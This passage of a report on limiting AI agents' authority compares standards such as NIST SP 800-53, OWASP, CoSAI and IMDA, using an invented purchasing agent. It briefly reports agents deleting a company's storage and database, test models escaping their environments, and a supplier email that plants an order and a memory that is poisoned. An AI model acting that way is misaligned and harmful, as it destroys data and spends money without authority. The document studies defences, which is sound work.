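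Some of the standards' requirements could not be turned into software rules. In Koch's example, the agent must also rank suppliers in a way that is fair, explainable and open to challenge. Software can check whether a supplier is on an approved list before an order goes out, but it cannot determine whether a ranking was fair, so Koch leaves that to audits and human review. A standard limited to rules that software can enforce would have to drop such requirements.

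The age of NIST's framework also helps explain its gaps on agents. NIST finished it in January 2023, when few companies had given language models tools and credentials. NIST is now revising it. The changes it attributes to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, and do not concern agents.

### Do security catalogues already fill the gap?

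Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, write that the ISO and NIST documents "deliberately stop short" of a complete design for controlling agents while they run. They treat this as a problem, but a defender of the standards could call it a sensible division of labour. An organisation can use an AI standard to think about risk, and its engineers can use a security standard to limit what software can do. Repeating access rules in every AI standard would only create several versions to keep consistent. NIST's AI framework refers readers to the agency's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks.

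The security side of that division is well developed. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies must use and anyone else may adopt. It includes least privilege (AC-6), control of information flow (AC-4) and protection of shared resources (SC-4). Unlike the AI standards, these controls apply directly to software.

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 partly support the defender. Under AC-6, a token for managing web domains should not have been able to delete PocketOS's storage. An enhancement to another control, SC-7, blocks network traffic unless someone has approved it, and would have blocked the connection that Anthropic's test models used. Neither fix needed a new idea about AI. The Copilot flaw gives the defender less support. The catalogue does call for measures to stop data leaving and for regular tests of them, but Microsoft's filters were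 already such a measure.

Applied to the purchasing agent, the three controls settle a good deal, and each leaves something for the company to decide.

| Control | What it settles | What the company still has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | The agent should not be able to edit contracts, or place orders above every buyer's limit | Whether the "task" is purchasing in general or Ana's current question |
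| AC-4, information flow | Software has to enforce the company's rules on where data may go | Which flows to allow, and how to recognise contract data after the model has reworded it |
| SC-4, shared resources | Leftovers from Ana's session must not reach Ben's | Which stored notes the two buyers may share, and who can permit it |

The least-privilege control, AC-6, covers users and "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an agent well. One optional enhancement addresses the confused deputy problem by preventing software from running with more privileges than the person using it. If the company applied this to the purchasing agent, the agent could not open the glassware contract when Ben asked it to.

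That would not stop the supplier's planted order for gloves, because Ana is allowed to buy gloves. It also would not make the agent's permissions narrower than Ana's. AC-6 limits access to what "assigned organizational tasks" require. For an employee, those tasks usually mean a job, and the company could read the phrase the same way for the agent. The agent could then still spend €5,000 when Ana was only asking what gloves cost.

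The company might not select AC-6. NIST gives organisations a starting set of controls for each level of potential harm. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an unofficial index of the catalogue, lists AC-6 only for the moderate and high levels. A company could easily class an agent that buys gloves and chairs as low.

NIST's information flow control, AC-4, governs where information may travel rather than who may read it. This matters for an agent that can both read contracts and email suppliers. The control works best when data carries labels, such as a tag that prevents one dataset from being combined with another. NIST recognises that it is harder to write rules for unstructured text, and suggests human review where software cannot decide.

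Almost everything in an agent's context is unstructured text. The company can label the glassware contract as confidential, but when the model restates the price in an email, the label does not automatically carry over to the email. NIST tells organisations to consider how firmly labels are attached to data, but it does not explain how to keep them attached after a language model rewrites the content.

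NIST's explanation of SC-4 does not cover the common pool of notes, although the control's wording seems to forbid it. SC-4 requires an organisation to prevent "unauthorized and unintended information transfer via shared system resources". NIST explains that this concerns information one user's work leaves in a resource that the system later reclaims and gives to someone else. The agent's notes are different because the host saves them on purpose so that it can load them again.

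The explanation also excludes components with only one user or role. In the purchasing system, only the service account opens the memory store, and Ana and Ben are both "buyers". A company could cite either fact to avoid the control. A strict assessor could answer that the sharing is still unauthorised and unintended, and I expect many would, but the text does not describe this case.

A companion volume, SP 800-53A, tells assessors how to check each control by examining documents, interviewing staff and testing the mechanisms. This is much more demanding than anything in the general AI standards, because an assessor can ask for the service account's permissions and then try to place a forbidden order. But many of the controls contain blanks marked "organization-defined", and the assessor has to use whatever the company filled in. AC-4, for example, requires the company to enforce its own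 information flow policies. If these allow contract data in supplier emails, the agent can pass the assessment and still send one supplier's prices to another.

The catalogue also has an optional control that requires two people to authorise an action, but the organisation decides which actions need it. The company could not use the catalogue to decide whether Ana should confirm a €4,800 order that she is entitled to place.

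The defender is therefore right about where the limits belong, and right that the AI standards leave them out on purpose. The catalogue supplies tested types of control. A company that applied them carefully would remove the worst of the purchasing agent's excess access, but it would still have to decide what counts as a task, whose authority applies to each request, and which notes may cross between buyers. NIST acknowledged gaps in its older guidance, writing in an appendix to the AI framework that existing frameworks could not account for the complex attack surface of AI systems. It has since begun work on overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular technologies, including agents.

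People who work in AI security also think permissions for agents still need work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank what the field should do next. Developing permission frameworks for agents came third in importance, behind a national deterrence strategy and better sharing of information about incidents. A risk management framework for agents came tenth in importance and fourth in cost-effectiveness.

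Insurers have a more practical reason to want detail, since they need to know what they are covering. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) call for prescriptive standards for agents, modelled on the work of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to address the new hazards of electricity. They cite one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups and different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

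Both groups include people who would profit from more detailed standards. Some members of Gekker's group disclose that they work for companies that sell security testing or agent monitoring. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which developed AIUC-1, a standard for agents. Their reports are good evidence that buyers and insurers want more than the general standards offer, but no evidence that prescriptive standards would reduce losses, an effect nobody has yet measured for agents.

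## What does guidance written for agents add?

Since late 2025, several organisations have tried to provide the detail that insurers and security teams wanted. For a company with an agent like Ana and Ben's, such guidance is useful if it limits what the agent may do and whose stored notes it may use, and explains how to test those limits. Most of the new guidance is reasonably good on actions and weakest on testing. On memory, it mainly separates one customer from another, or one session from the next, which does little for two buyers who share an employer and an agent.

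### Where the guidance comes from

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, lists ten risks, with advice on reducing each one. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that hundreds of people contributed and that the reviewers included experts from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute.

Singapore followed in January 2026 with its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, written by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as the world's first comprehensive guide for enterprises that deploy agents. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do either way.

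The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published *Agentic Identity and Access Management* in March 2026, with contributions from staff at Intel, IBM, Google, Amazon and other companies. The document reads more like an engineering specification than the others do, with requirements marked MUST or SHOULD.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is separate from the IMDA framework, although IMDA took part in both. The Consensus's companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles and collects examples of how companies and governments apply them.

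Outside auditors certify agents against AIUC-1, a standard the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company published in 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, also from 2025, lists 243 control objectives for AI services in general, and a company can publish its own assessment against them for customers to check.

### What NIST has published so far

NIST has several agent projects under way but has mostly published questions and advice. In February 2026 it launched a programme on agent standards. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST promised guidelines "in the months ahead", but the announcement itself sets no limits.

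A concept paper from the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is closer to the purchasing company's problems. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several places. Suppose Ben is allowed to see what the company paid for each laboratory order, and the supplier's list prices are public. The agent could calculate Ana's 12% discount from these prices and tell him, without opening her notes or the contract.

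Booth and colleagues wrote the paper to collect comments for a planned project, so they didn't answer these questions. The project should produce a practice guide with examples that NIST builds from commercial products. The project covers agents inside a company and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. None of the paper's questions is about notes that an agent keeps between sessions.

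The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST staff used the comments in an August blog post, *Back to the Future*, which criticises five habits: sharing a person's credentials with an agent, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under a user's local account, and relying too heavily on human approval. The purchasing agent's service account is a clear case of broad access. The post recommends giving each agent its own identity and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. These posts offer useful advice, but they don't change what NIST's catalogue of controls requires.

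NIST's planned overlays for the catalogue, SP 800-53, could add detail to those requirements. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. NIST first sought comment on the idea in August 2025 and renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence." As of October 20, 2026, the only draft text NIST listed was an annotated outline for predictive AI, so neither agent overlay had a public draft.

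A single-agent overlay could settle some of what the catalogue leaves open. It could, for instance, define the "task" in the least-privilege control as the user's current request rather than the agent's general job. For now, the purchasing company has to decide which meaning applies.

US agencies have moved faster on agents in training and testing, after models got out of test environments this year. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises developers to limit an agent's access to what its intended tasks require and, where possible, to let it reach only approved network addresses. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

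### Limits on what an agent may do

Almost all of this guidance includes least privilege, but how much the principle would change depends on its wording. IMDA wants developers to use least privilege "to limit tools available to each agent". Ana and Ben share one agent, so a limit per agent could remove a tool that neither buyer needs, but it would leave Ben with every tool that Ana needs. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) notes that the framework applies the principle to data as well as tools. The agent needs the glassware contract for Ana, so a limit per agent would also leave it with that contract when it works for Ben.

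Bengio and colleagues advise developers to scope permissions more narrowly, "to the current task rather than to a persistent agent identity". If Ana only asks what gloves cost, the ordering tool should be unavailable until she asks for something that needs it.

They also divide the work between companies. The agent's developer builds the check that runs before each tool call, the company that deploys the agent decides which actions need fresh authorisation, and the cloud platform supplies an isolated place for the agent to run. The purchasing company could use this division when negotiating with a vendor, but it would still need a way for software to work out Ana's task from a sentence she typed, which is the harder problem.

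OWASP's list covers excess authority mainly in two entries, on tool misuse and on identity and privilege abuse. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the first as agents bending legitimate tools "into destructive outputs", and the second as leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. The entry on tool misuse recommends a separate profile for each tool, so that an email tool used for summaries cannot send or delete anything. With a profile suited to its job, the purchasing agent could still answer suppliers but could not delete messages.

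The same list introduced the principle of least agency. OWASP argues that unnecessary autonomy gives attackers more to exploit without making the agent more useful. The principle gives the purchasing company a good reason to review its €4,800 orders, but it doesn't set an amount at which reviews should start.

OWASP's classification of incidents can mislead someone who reads only one entry. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the Replit deletion as an example of rogue agents, alongside concealment and self-directed action. But a separate database with its own credentials would have saved Jason Lemkin's data. A company that read only the entry on rogue agents might look for a better-behaved model instead of limiting what the agent's credentials allow.

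CoSAI is the most specific about authority. It separates an agent's own permissions from those it borrows from a user, and requires both to stay visible in credentials and logs. Borrowed permissions "MUST NOT expand beyond the delegating principal's effective permissions". Under that rule, the agent could not open the glassware contract for Ben, because Ben cannot open it himself. CoSAI also requires software to check authority at the final tool, not only at the first gateway the request passes through. The ordering service would therefore need the identity of the buyer making the request, which a single service account cannot provide.

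CoSAI illustrates its rules with an agent that processes invoices. In its sample policy, the agent may make a payment only if all of these conditions hold:

- the agent has the role of invoice agent
- the user is an accounts-payable analyst
- the amount is at most 5,000
- the supplier is on an approved list
- a risk score is below 70

Ana and Ben's company could adapt this in an afternoon by giving each buyer a separate limit. It would then block a €4,800 order from Ben and any order to an unknown supplier. But it might not block the planted order for 400 boxes of gloves. At €9 a box, the order costs €3,600, which is below Ana's limit, and the supplier who sent the email is probably on the approved list. Only the risk score could catch it, and CoSAI doesn't specify how to calculate one. Fifty orders of €999 would also pass if checked one at a time. CoSAI recommends monitoring for unusual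 patterns and human approval for high-impact actions, but leaves the thresholds to the company.

CoSAI also suggests a way to handle permissions that are risky only in combination. A policy can mark an agent as "tainted" once it has handled sensitive data, and bar it from outside services until the mark clears. Under this policy, the purchasing agent could read the glassware contract but could not email a competing supplier straight afterwards. It also couldn't email the glassware supplier about the contract, so Ana would soon want an exception.

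Singapore's IMDA framework gives more detail than CoSAI on when a person should decide. It lists four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and user-set boundaries. These would give a manager a reason to review the €4,800 order if the company had classed orders of that size as high-stakes.

A few governments have written rules specific enough that a violation would be clear. Bengio and colleagues report that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology recommended that deployers not let agents use administrator privileges. An assessor could check this in minutes. The purchasing agent would probably pass, though, because an account can place orders of any size without those privileges. Bengio and colleagues describe least privilege as a baseline across the frameworks they compared, but acknowledge that it "is not yet an enforceable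 regulation".

That agreement is real, but part of it is shared vocabulary. The documents draw on one another and on the same few companies' descriptions of their own products. They show that experts in several countries recommend least privilege for agents, but not how many deployed agents follow it or how much harm it has prevented.

### Limits on what an agent may remember

The guidance on memory is mostly written for cases involving outsiders or separate customers. OWASP's list has an entry on memory and context poisoning, which, according to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, "reshaped behaviour long after the initial interaction". A supplier's planted line about skipping confirmation would fit this entry well. The entry also advises keeping different users' sessions apart, which is closer to Ana and Ben's situation, but the company still has to decide what to do with notes meant to last beyond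 a session.

Bengio and colleagues give the fullest advice on memory. They recommend that developers "validate new information before it is written to long-term memory" and save checkpoints for restoring an earlier state. They also recommend that deployers isolate sessions and that cloud platforms clear each session's memory when it ends. They cite Tencent Cloud, which runs each session in its own virtual machine and wipes the memory afterwards.

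These measures would keep Ana's open conversation out of Ben's. They would do less to separate the notes, because the agent is meant to use those in later sessions. Ben's preference for no comparison quotes would probably pass validation, because it is true. The mistake was saving it without his name, and a check for false or malicious content isn't designed to catch that. Restoring a checkpoint would help only after someone found the problem, and it might also erase good notes that Ana had saved since the checkpoint.

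Bengio and colleagues also tell deployers to "actively maintain policies governing memory retention, access, and rollback". The purchasing company could write the rule it needs into such a policy, but it would have to decide the rule's content itself, including whether Ana, her manager or nobody may release her supplier notes to Ben.

CoSAI describes a failure much like the one at Asana. A data-analysis agent works for several customers, called tenants, and reuses one tenant's prompts and intermediate results in another's work. To prevent this, CoSAI calls for separate agent identities and audit logs for each tenant, and allows delegation between tenants only when both have agreed. CoSAI sets no rule for what an agent may store about one user and load for another in the same tenant. Ana and Ben belong to the same tenant, so the system could follow every tenant rule and still give Ben the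 discount.

The auditable schemes share this weakness. The 2025 version of AIUC-1 requires safeguards against exposing one customer's data to another, and the AI Controls Matrix includes tenant-separation rules inherited from the Cloud Security Alliance's older catalogue for cloud services. Both would matter a great deal to a vendor selling the same purchasing agent to a hundred companies. But if one company runs the agent for its own staff, an auditor could reasonably conclude that there is only one customer and nothing to separate. The company could ask the auditor to treat each of its buyers as a separate customer, but it would have to recognize the need itself.

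IMDA's framework addresses memory indirectly, by calling for checks after deployment that an agent still "works as expected and is not affected by model drift". An agent that stops collecting quotes for Ana has arguably drifted, but the checks would catch this only if someone had recorded that it used to collect them.

### What the guidance offers on testing

Testing an agent's limits requires a forbidden result, a way to attempt it, and a record of what happened. CoSAI is strong on records. Its principle "prove control on demand" means an organisation can work out from its logs which agents were active, what each was allowed to do, on whose behalf it acted and which policy justified each action. If the purchasing company had kept such logs, it could find every time the agent opened a laboratory contract for Ben.

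But logs only record what people have already tried. If Ben has never asked about glassware, the log can't show whether the system would refuse him, so someone has to sign in as Ben and ask.

Bengio and colleagues do call for such attempts. They want deployers to test their own tool connections, including by simulating a tool that an attacker has taken over, and they want independent evaluators to try agents in realistic conditions. For grading the results, they cite Anthropic's advice to use a fixed software check where possible, a model as judge where necessary, and people for further validation. A fixed check would suit most of the purchasing agent's limits, since software can check, for example, whether an order above €1,000 went through for Ben. Bengio and colleagues concede that testing has fewer established practices than other stages of an agent's lifecycle, and they don't set a pass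 mark.

AIUC-1 adds a testing schedule. Its 2025 version requires outside experts to test an agent's tool calls at least every three months, which makes sense for a product whose model and tools keep changing. However, these tests depend on the company's list of forbidden calls. If the company never wrote down that Ben may not see laboratory contracts, the testers might watch the agent open one for him and record the call as successful.

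The AI Controls Matrix suits buyers who want to compare vendors, because every vendor answers the same questions. But the answers are self-assessments, which are weaker evidence than tests. For example, a vendor can truthfully say it applies least privilege if it limits each agent to the tools needed to serve all of its users combined. IMDA's wording permits that reading.

The table compares the documents on the points that matter to the purchasing company.

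| Guidance | Limit on actions | Limit on memory | Help with testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agent list | Narrow profile for each tool; no unnecessary autonomy | Guard stored notes against poisoning; keep sessions apart | Attack examples to adapt |
| IMDA's framework | Least privilege for each agent; four triggers for human approval | Check for drift after deployment | Company designs the checks |
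| Bengio and colleagues | Permissions for the current task, with a check before each call | Validate before saving; isolate sessions; allow rollback | Says who should test, with no pass mark |
| CoSAI | Never more than the user's own permissions; check at every tool | Separates tenants' identities and logs, not users' notes | Questions that logs should answer |
| Booth and colleagues | Asks how to set least privilege | None | None |
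| NIST's agent overlays | No public draft by October 20, 2026 | No public draft | No public draft |
| AIUC-1 (2025 version) | Restrict unsafe tool calls | Separate customers' data | Outside tests every three months |
| AI Controls Matrix | Least privilege for access in general | Separate tenants | Self-assessment against common questions |

A company that combined CoSAI's rule on borrowed permissions with Bengio and colleagues' task-based scope would have a better action policy than any general standard provides. No similar combination produces a complete memory policy for an agent shared by two users.

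### Detailed rules now, or later?

Some caution about binding rules is reasonable, because engineers still disagree about basic design. Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. CoSAI recommends a persistent identity for each agent and a separate one for each running copy, while Bengio and colleagues would rather attach permissions to the task. NIST wrote in August that specialists were "still coalescing around preferred and standardized agentic deployment models". A mandatory standard written this year might have to pick one of these designs, and companies could spend years complying with the wrong one.

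Agents also change faster than standards bodies usually work. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. A rule that suits an agent that works for an hour may not suit one that works for a week and starts other agents.

Detailed rules can backfire even when the technology has not changed. NIST warns that people who see too many approval requests start to click "allow" without reading them. If a rule required a person to approve every order, the purchasing company could comply and still catch fewer bad orders than it would by reviewing only the large ones.

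However, many of the necessary tools already exist. NIST's August post states that organisations can already issue short-lived, tightly limited credentials, although the standards for agents will develop further. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this claim; PocketOS, for example, needed a token with narrower permissions.

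Insurers normally offer limited cover, then improve their terms as they collect data on losses. Trout and colleagues argue that data on agents would describe systems customers had already replaced, so they want prescriptive standards now, with frequent audits and quick revisions. They also cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors, so clear rules might speed up adoption. The lead author's company sells such a standard, but the argument about outdated data holds regardless.

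Much of this disagreement goes away if standards separate rules about results from rules about design. The rules "the agent must not open a record for a user who may not open it" and "a note saved for one user must not reach another without permission" would have made sense on the shared computer in Hardy's story, and they will probably still make sense for whatever agent replaces this one. Standards bodies could require both now and let companies meet them with any type of credential or memory store. There is more reason to delay rules on token formats, identity schemes and approval thresholds, or to leave them to the companies that know what a normal order looks like.

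Some results need to be narrowed before they can become rules of this kind. A rule that an outsider's email must not influence an order would forbid Ana's agent from acting on a genuine price list. Software can enforce a narrower rule that an email must never raise a spending limit or replace a confirmation.

NIST's slow pace is defensible because federal agencies have to use its catalogue, so a mistake there would spread widely. The purchasing company has less reason to wait, since its agent is already placing orders and the company can change its own rules next month if they turn out to be wrong.

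## How much authority does a task need, and how should it be delegated?

Almost all guidance for agents recommends least privilege, but the purchasing company still has to work out what "least" means when Ana types "we're nearly out of gloves, can you sort it out?" The agent will have to search the catalogue. It may also have to open a contract, email a supplier and spend several hundred euros, none of which Ana mentioned.

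### Why the minimum is hard to find

The purchasing agent has no fixed program from which an engineer could list the permissions it needs, and its steps depend on what it finds. If the usual gloves are in stock, it needs one search and one order. If the supplier has discontinued them, it may need access to the contract, the email tool and a second supplier. A company that fixes the permissions before the agent starts has to grant every permission the agent might need or accept that some tasks will fail.

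Ana's request does not define the agent's authority either. Surapani and colleagues point out that a request like "triage these tickets" expresses a goal, while software needs an "authorization envelope" that sets out the permitted operations, objects, recipients and time, and how far the agent may pass its authority on. Someone has to translate the goal into that envelope. If Ana fills in a form for every purchase, the agent saves her little work. If the model translates the request, it sets its own limits, and a supplier whose email it has just read may influence them.

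Christodorescu and colleagues describe one safe option, which is to clear the agent's context and work out new permissions for each new task. Outside text then has no effect on the limits, but the agent also loses its record of which gloves Ana rejected a minute ago.

Starting an agent with few permissions and letting it request more is often a better compromise. According to Surapani and colleagues, the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol supports this. When a tool rejects a call because the agent's permission is too narrow, the agent's software can request a wider one. The company can then refuse, though Ana will soon stop reading the requests if there are too many.

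### Five levels at which to limit authority

Surapani and colleagues define least privilege at five levels. The table applies them to Ana's gloves, assuming she has set a €400 budget.

| Level | Limit for this task | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | The agent sees the catalogue and the ordering tool | It opens contracts it has no use for |
| Call | It can order only when Ana has asked for a purchase | A question about prices turns into an order |
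| Arguments | Gloves only, from an approved supplier, for at most €400 | It orders 400 boxes for €3,600 |
| Data returned | The contract system returns the glove price and nothing else | Ana's glassware discount enters the context and ends up in an email |
| Delegation | A sub-agent that compares prices can search but not order | The sub-agent places an order of its own |

The limit on arguments is probably the most valuable of these for the purchasing company. A supplier's planted order for 400 boxes would pass a check against Ana's general limit of €5,000 but fail one against the €400 limit she set for this task. The limit on returned data is easy to overlook, because an agent with permission to read a contract usually receives the whole document.

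Tighter limits also block legitimate work. If the price of gloves has risen and Ana's usual order now costs €430, the agent has to check with her before ordering. Surapani and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a least-privilege system by the attacks it stops and also by its wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users. They add that the field has no agreed criteria for this.

### Measuring excess authority

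Suppose an audit finds 40 permissions on the agent's service account, and reordering gloves takes 6 of them. The other 34, or 85%, are excess. This percentage is easy to calculate and useful to track. If it rises after a vendor updates a tool, the agent has gained authority that nobody at the company decided to give it.

The count can be a badly misleading measure of danger, though, because it treats every permission as equal. Suppose 33 of the 34 excess permissions let the agent read public catalogue pages, and the last lets it make transfers from a bank account holding €200,000. The table compares two ways of removing excess permissions.

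| Change | Excess permissions left | Money exposed through them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | €200,000 |
| Remove the 33 catalogue permissions | 1 | €200,000 |
| Remove the bank transfer permission | 33 | €0 |

The company could report a 97% reduction after the first clean-up without having protected any money.

The count also leaves out the six permissions the task needs. One of them lets the agent place orders, currently with no upper limit. Capping it at €400 would make the agent much safer but would leave the count of excess permissions at 34. The six are also an estimate. If an engineer takes them from last month's logs, the list will omit the permission to cancel an order, because nobody used it.

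A better audit would record the worst result each permission could allow, including the necessary ones, and OpenAI's "maximum completed effect" for the agent as a whole. Where money is at stake, both are sums in euros. A leaked contract has no obvious price, so the company should probably list such permissions separately instead of combining everything into one score.

### A formal theory of least autonomy

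*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* measures how widely an agent's permissions spread across an organisation, which a count also leaves out. The measure also includes what the agent can reach by influencing other agents.

The theory arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, departments below it and individual resources at the ends. The "blast radius" between two actions on different resources is

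d(a, b) = F / 2^(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both resources, where the whole company has depth 0. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Two actions on the same resource have a blast radius of zero.

Suppose Purchasing is a department at depth 1, with laboratory and furniture branches at depth 2. Contracts have an F of 1.75, one of the paper's values for sensitive resources.

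| Pair of resources | D | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratory contracts | 2 | 1.75 / 32 = 0.055 |
| A laboratory contract and a furniture contract | 1 | 1.75 / 8 = 0.22 |
| A laboratory contract and a payroll file in another department | 0 | 1.75 / 2 = 0.88 |

Each step up the tree multiplies the distance by four, while sensitivity can at most double it, so a step always increases the distance more than sensitivity can. The paper uses this to prove that the distance between two resources is never more than the larger of their distances to any third resource. A limit on distance therefore divides a company's resources into groups that do not overlap.

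The theory then adds influence between agents. One agent can influence another if it writes to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The influence counts only if the largest distance between the relevant actions of the two agents reaches a threshold, θ. An agent's "effective autonomy" is the set of its own actions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. A system satisfies least autonomy when three conditions hold:

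- **Limited spread.** No two actions in any agent's effective autonomy are further apart than a budget, τ.
- **Permitted influence.** The company has explicitly allowed every influence that reaches θ.
- **No collusion.** No agent influences another whose access it approves, or one that approves its own access. Influence also must not bring together areas that company policy keeps apart.

"Collusion" here describes an arrangement of permissions and requires no bad intent.

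If the company sets τ at 0.1 and θ at 0.2, the purchasing agent fails because it handles laboratory and furniture contracts that are 0.22 apart. The company could replace it with two agents, each with the contracts, orders and mailbox of one branch, and both would be within the budget. But if an engineer lets them message each other, both fail, even though neither has gained a permission. In the theory, every message channel counts as two-way, because a reply can carry planted instructions back to the agent that asked.

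The paper also proves that lowering θ can only add influences, so any collusion problem found at a looser setting also appears at a stricter one. Its worked example includes two agents that both stay within their budget. One requests the release of a resource, and the other approves it after reading evidence that the first one wrote. Someone reviewing each agent's permissions separately could easily miss the problem.

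However, an approver nearly always has to read something from the person or agent making the request, so this condition could flag many ordinary approvals. The paper treats a flag as a reason for review rather than proof of an attack. That is sensible, but the formal condition makes no exception for approvals that have passed review.

The theory assumes that the company has an accurate tree, accurate sensitivity labels and an accurate list of who approves what, and the company must choose θ and τ itself. The theory ignores time, the order of actions and what each action does, so it treats the distance between reading a contract and deleting it as zero. It also has no label for financial loss. The example organisation is invented, and nobody has yet measured how often the method raises false alarms. The method could help the company decide whether Ana and Ben should share an agent, but not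 how much either of them should be able to spend.

### Passwords, keys and tokens

After the company decides what the agent may do for Ana, it must express that limit in a credential that other systems can check. How much of the limit is preserved depends on which credential the company chooses.

| | Shared password | Long-lived key | Short-lived token for one service and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
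| Who appears in the ordering service's log | Ana, even if the agent placed the order | The account that owns the key | The agent, acting for Ana |
| What the holder can do | Anything Ana can | Usually anything the account can | Order gloves for up to €400 |
| Where it works | Every system that accepts Ana's password | The service that issued the key | The ordering service |
| How long a thief can use it | Until Ana changes it | Until someone revokes it | A few minutes |

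NIST warns that keys and ordinary tokens do not prove who is using them, and that companies often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. PocketOS's agent found its token in an unrelated file. A token that works only with a secret held by the agent's host is much harder to steal. But no credential shows that the agent had a good reason to use it. An agent misled by a planted email will still present a valid token.

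The host also needs a way to obtain tokens. Surapani and colleagues recommend giving it a separate credential that only proves which program is running, because a starting credential that also granted authority could give access to everything. A token service then checks the user, the company's policy and the proposed call before granting authority for a particular action.

Many companies already issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets one program act for a user without knowing the user's password. Ana signs in to an authorisation server and approves what the agent may do, and the server gives the agent's host a token. The token lists scopes, which are short labels such as "orders.write". That scope would let the agent order anything from any supplier at any price.

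*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, an internet standard by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, lets a program request permission using a detailed, structured record. Its example is a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A", with the merchant's account number. Ana's record could contain the product, the supplier and the €400 maximum. Each service defines what its own fields mean, so this works only if the ordering service understands the record and enforces it.

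Transaction tokens carry such details through a company's internal systems. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describe a service that exchanges an incoming credential for a signed token tied to one transaction. The token records the user, the purpose and details that must stay the same, such as the quantity in an order. It is valid only for minutes (six in the draft's sample token) and only inside one group of systems that share security rules.

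A short token lifetime limits misuse but does not rule it out. Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that a thief could reuse a token before it expires, unless the receiving service keeps a record of the transactions it has already received. Reuse could create a duplicate order at the purchasing company. If Ana cancels her request after two minutes, a six-minute token remains valid for four more minutes unless something revokes it. The draft, which was still unfinished in July 2026, leaves each service to decide whether a valid token permits the requested action.

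### From Ana to a sub-agent

With suitable tokens, Ana's authority could pass through the system like this:

1. Ana may spend up to €5,000 on laboratory supplies. She asks the agent to reorder gloves for at most €400, and the agent receives a token with that limit. It names Ana as the user and the agent as the party acting for her.
2. The agent starts a sub-agent to compare prices. The sub-agent's token still names Ana, but it only permits catalogue searches.
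3. The sub-agent reports that the best price is €9 a box.
4. The agent uses its own token to order 40 boxes for €360. The ordering service checks the user, the agent, the product and the amount.

The authority shrinks at each handover, from €5,000 of laboratory supplies to €400 of gloves to no spending. Security engineers call this monotonic attenuation. CoSAI also recommends limiting the number of handovers and ensuring that withdrawing a delegation cancels any authority passed on from it. If Ana withdraws her delegation, the sub-agent's token should stop working too. Surapani and colleagues consider this kind of cancellation an unsolved problem when a sub-agent has already saved data or has calls waiting.

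Many systems do not preserve this chain. The main agent may summarise Ana's request as "get gloves" and start a sub-agent that signs in with the host's general credential. The ordering service then recognises the host but has no record of Ana or her €400 limit.

Tulshibagwale and colleagues require that a replacement transaction token never permit more actions than the original. They let it last longer, but advise limiting how often a service replaces a token. Other drafts adapt these ideas to agents. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes replacing the token whenever one agent hands over to another, while keeping the original user and agent identities. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses agents that act for people across organisations. Both are individual proposals, so a company that builds on them now may have to change its system later.

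Software can enforce the shrinking rule only if it can determine which of two permissions is smaller. Comparing €360 with €400 is trivial, but whether "laboratory consumables" is narrower than "gloves and glassware" depends on how the ordering service sorts its products. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method can compare two arbitrary requests. Permission to write, for example, may include permission to read in one service but not in another.

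### When authority grows along the way

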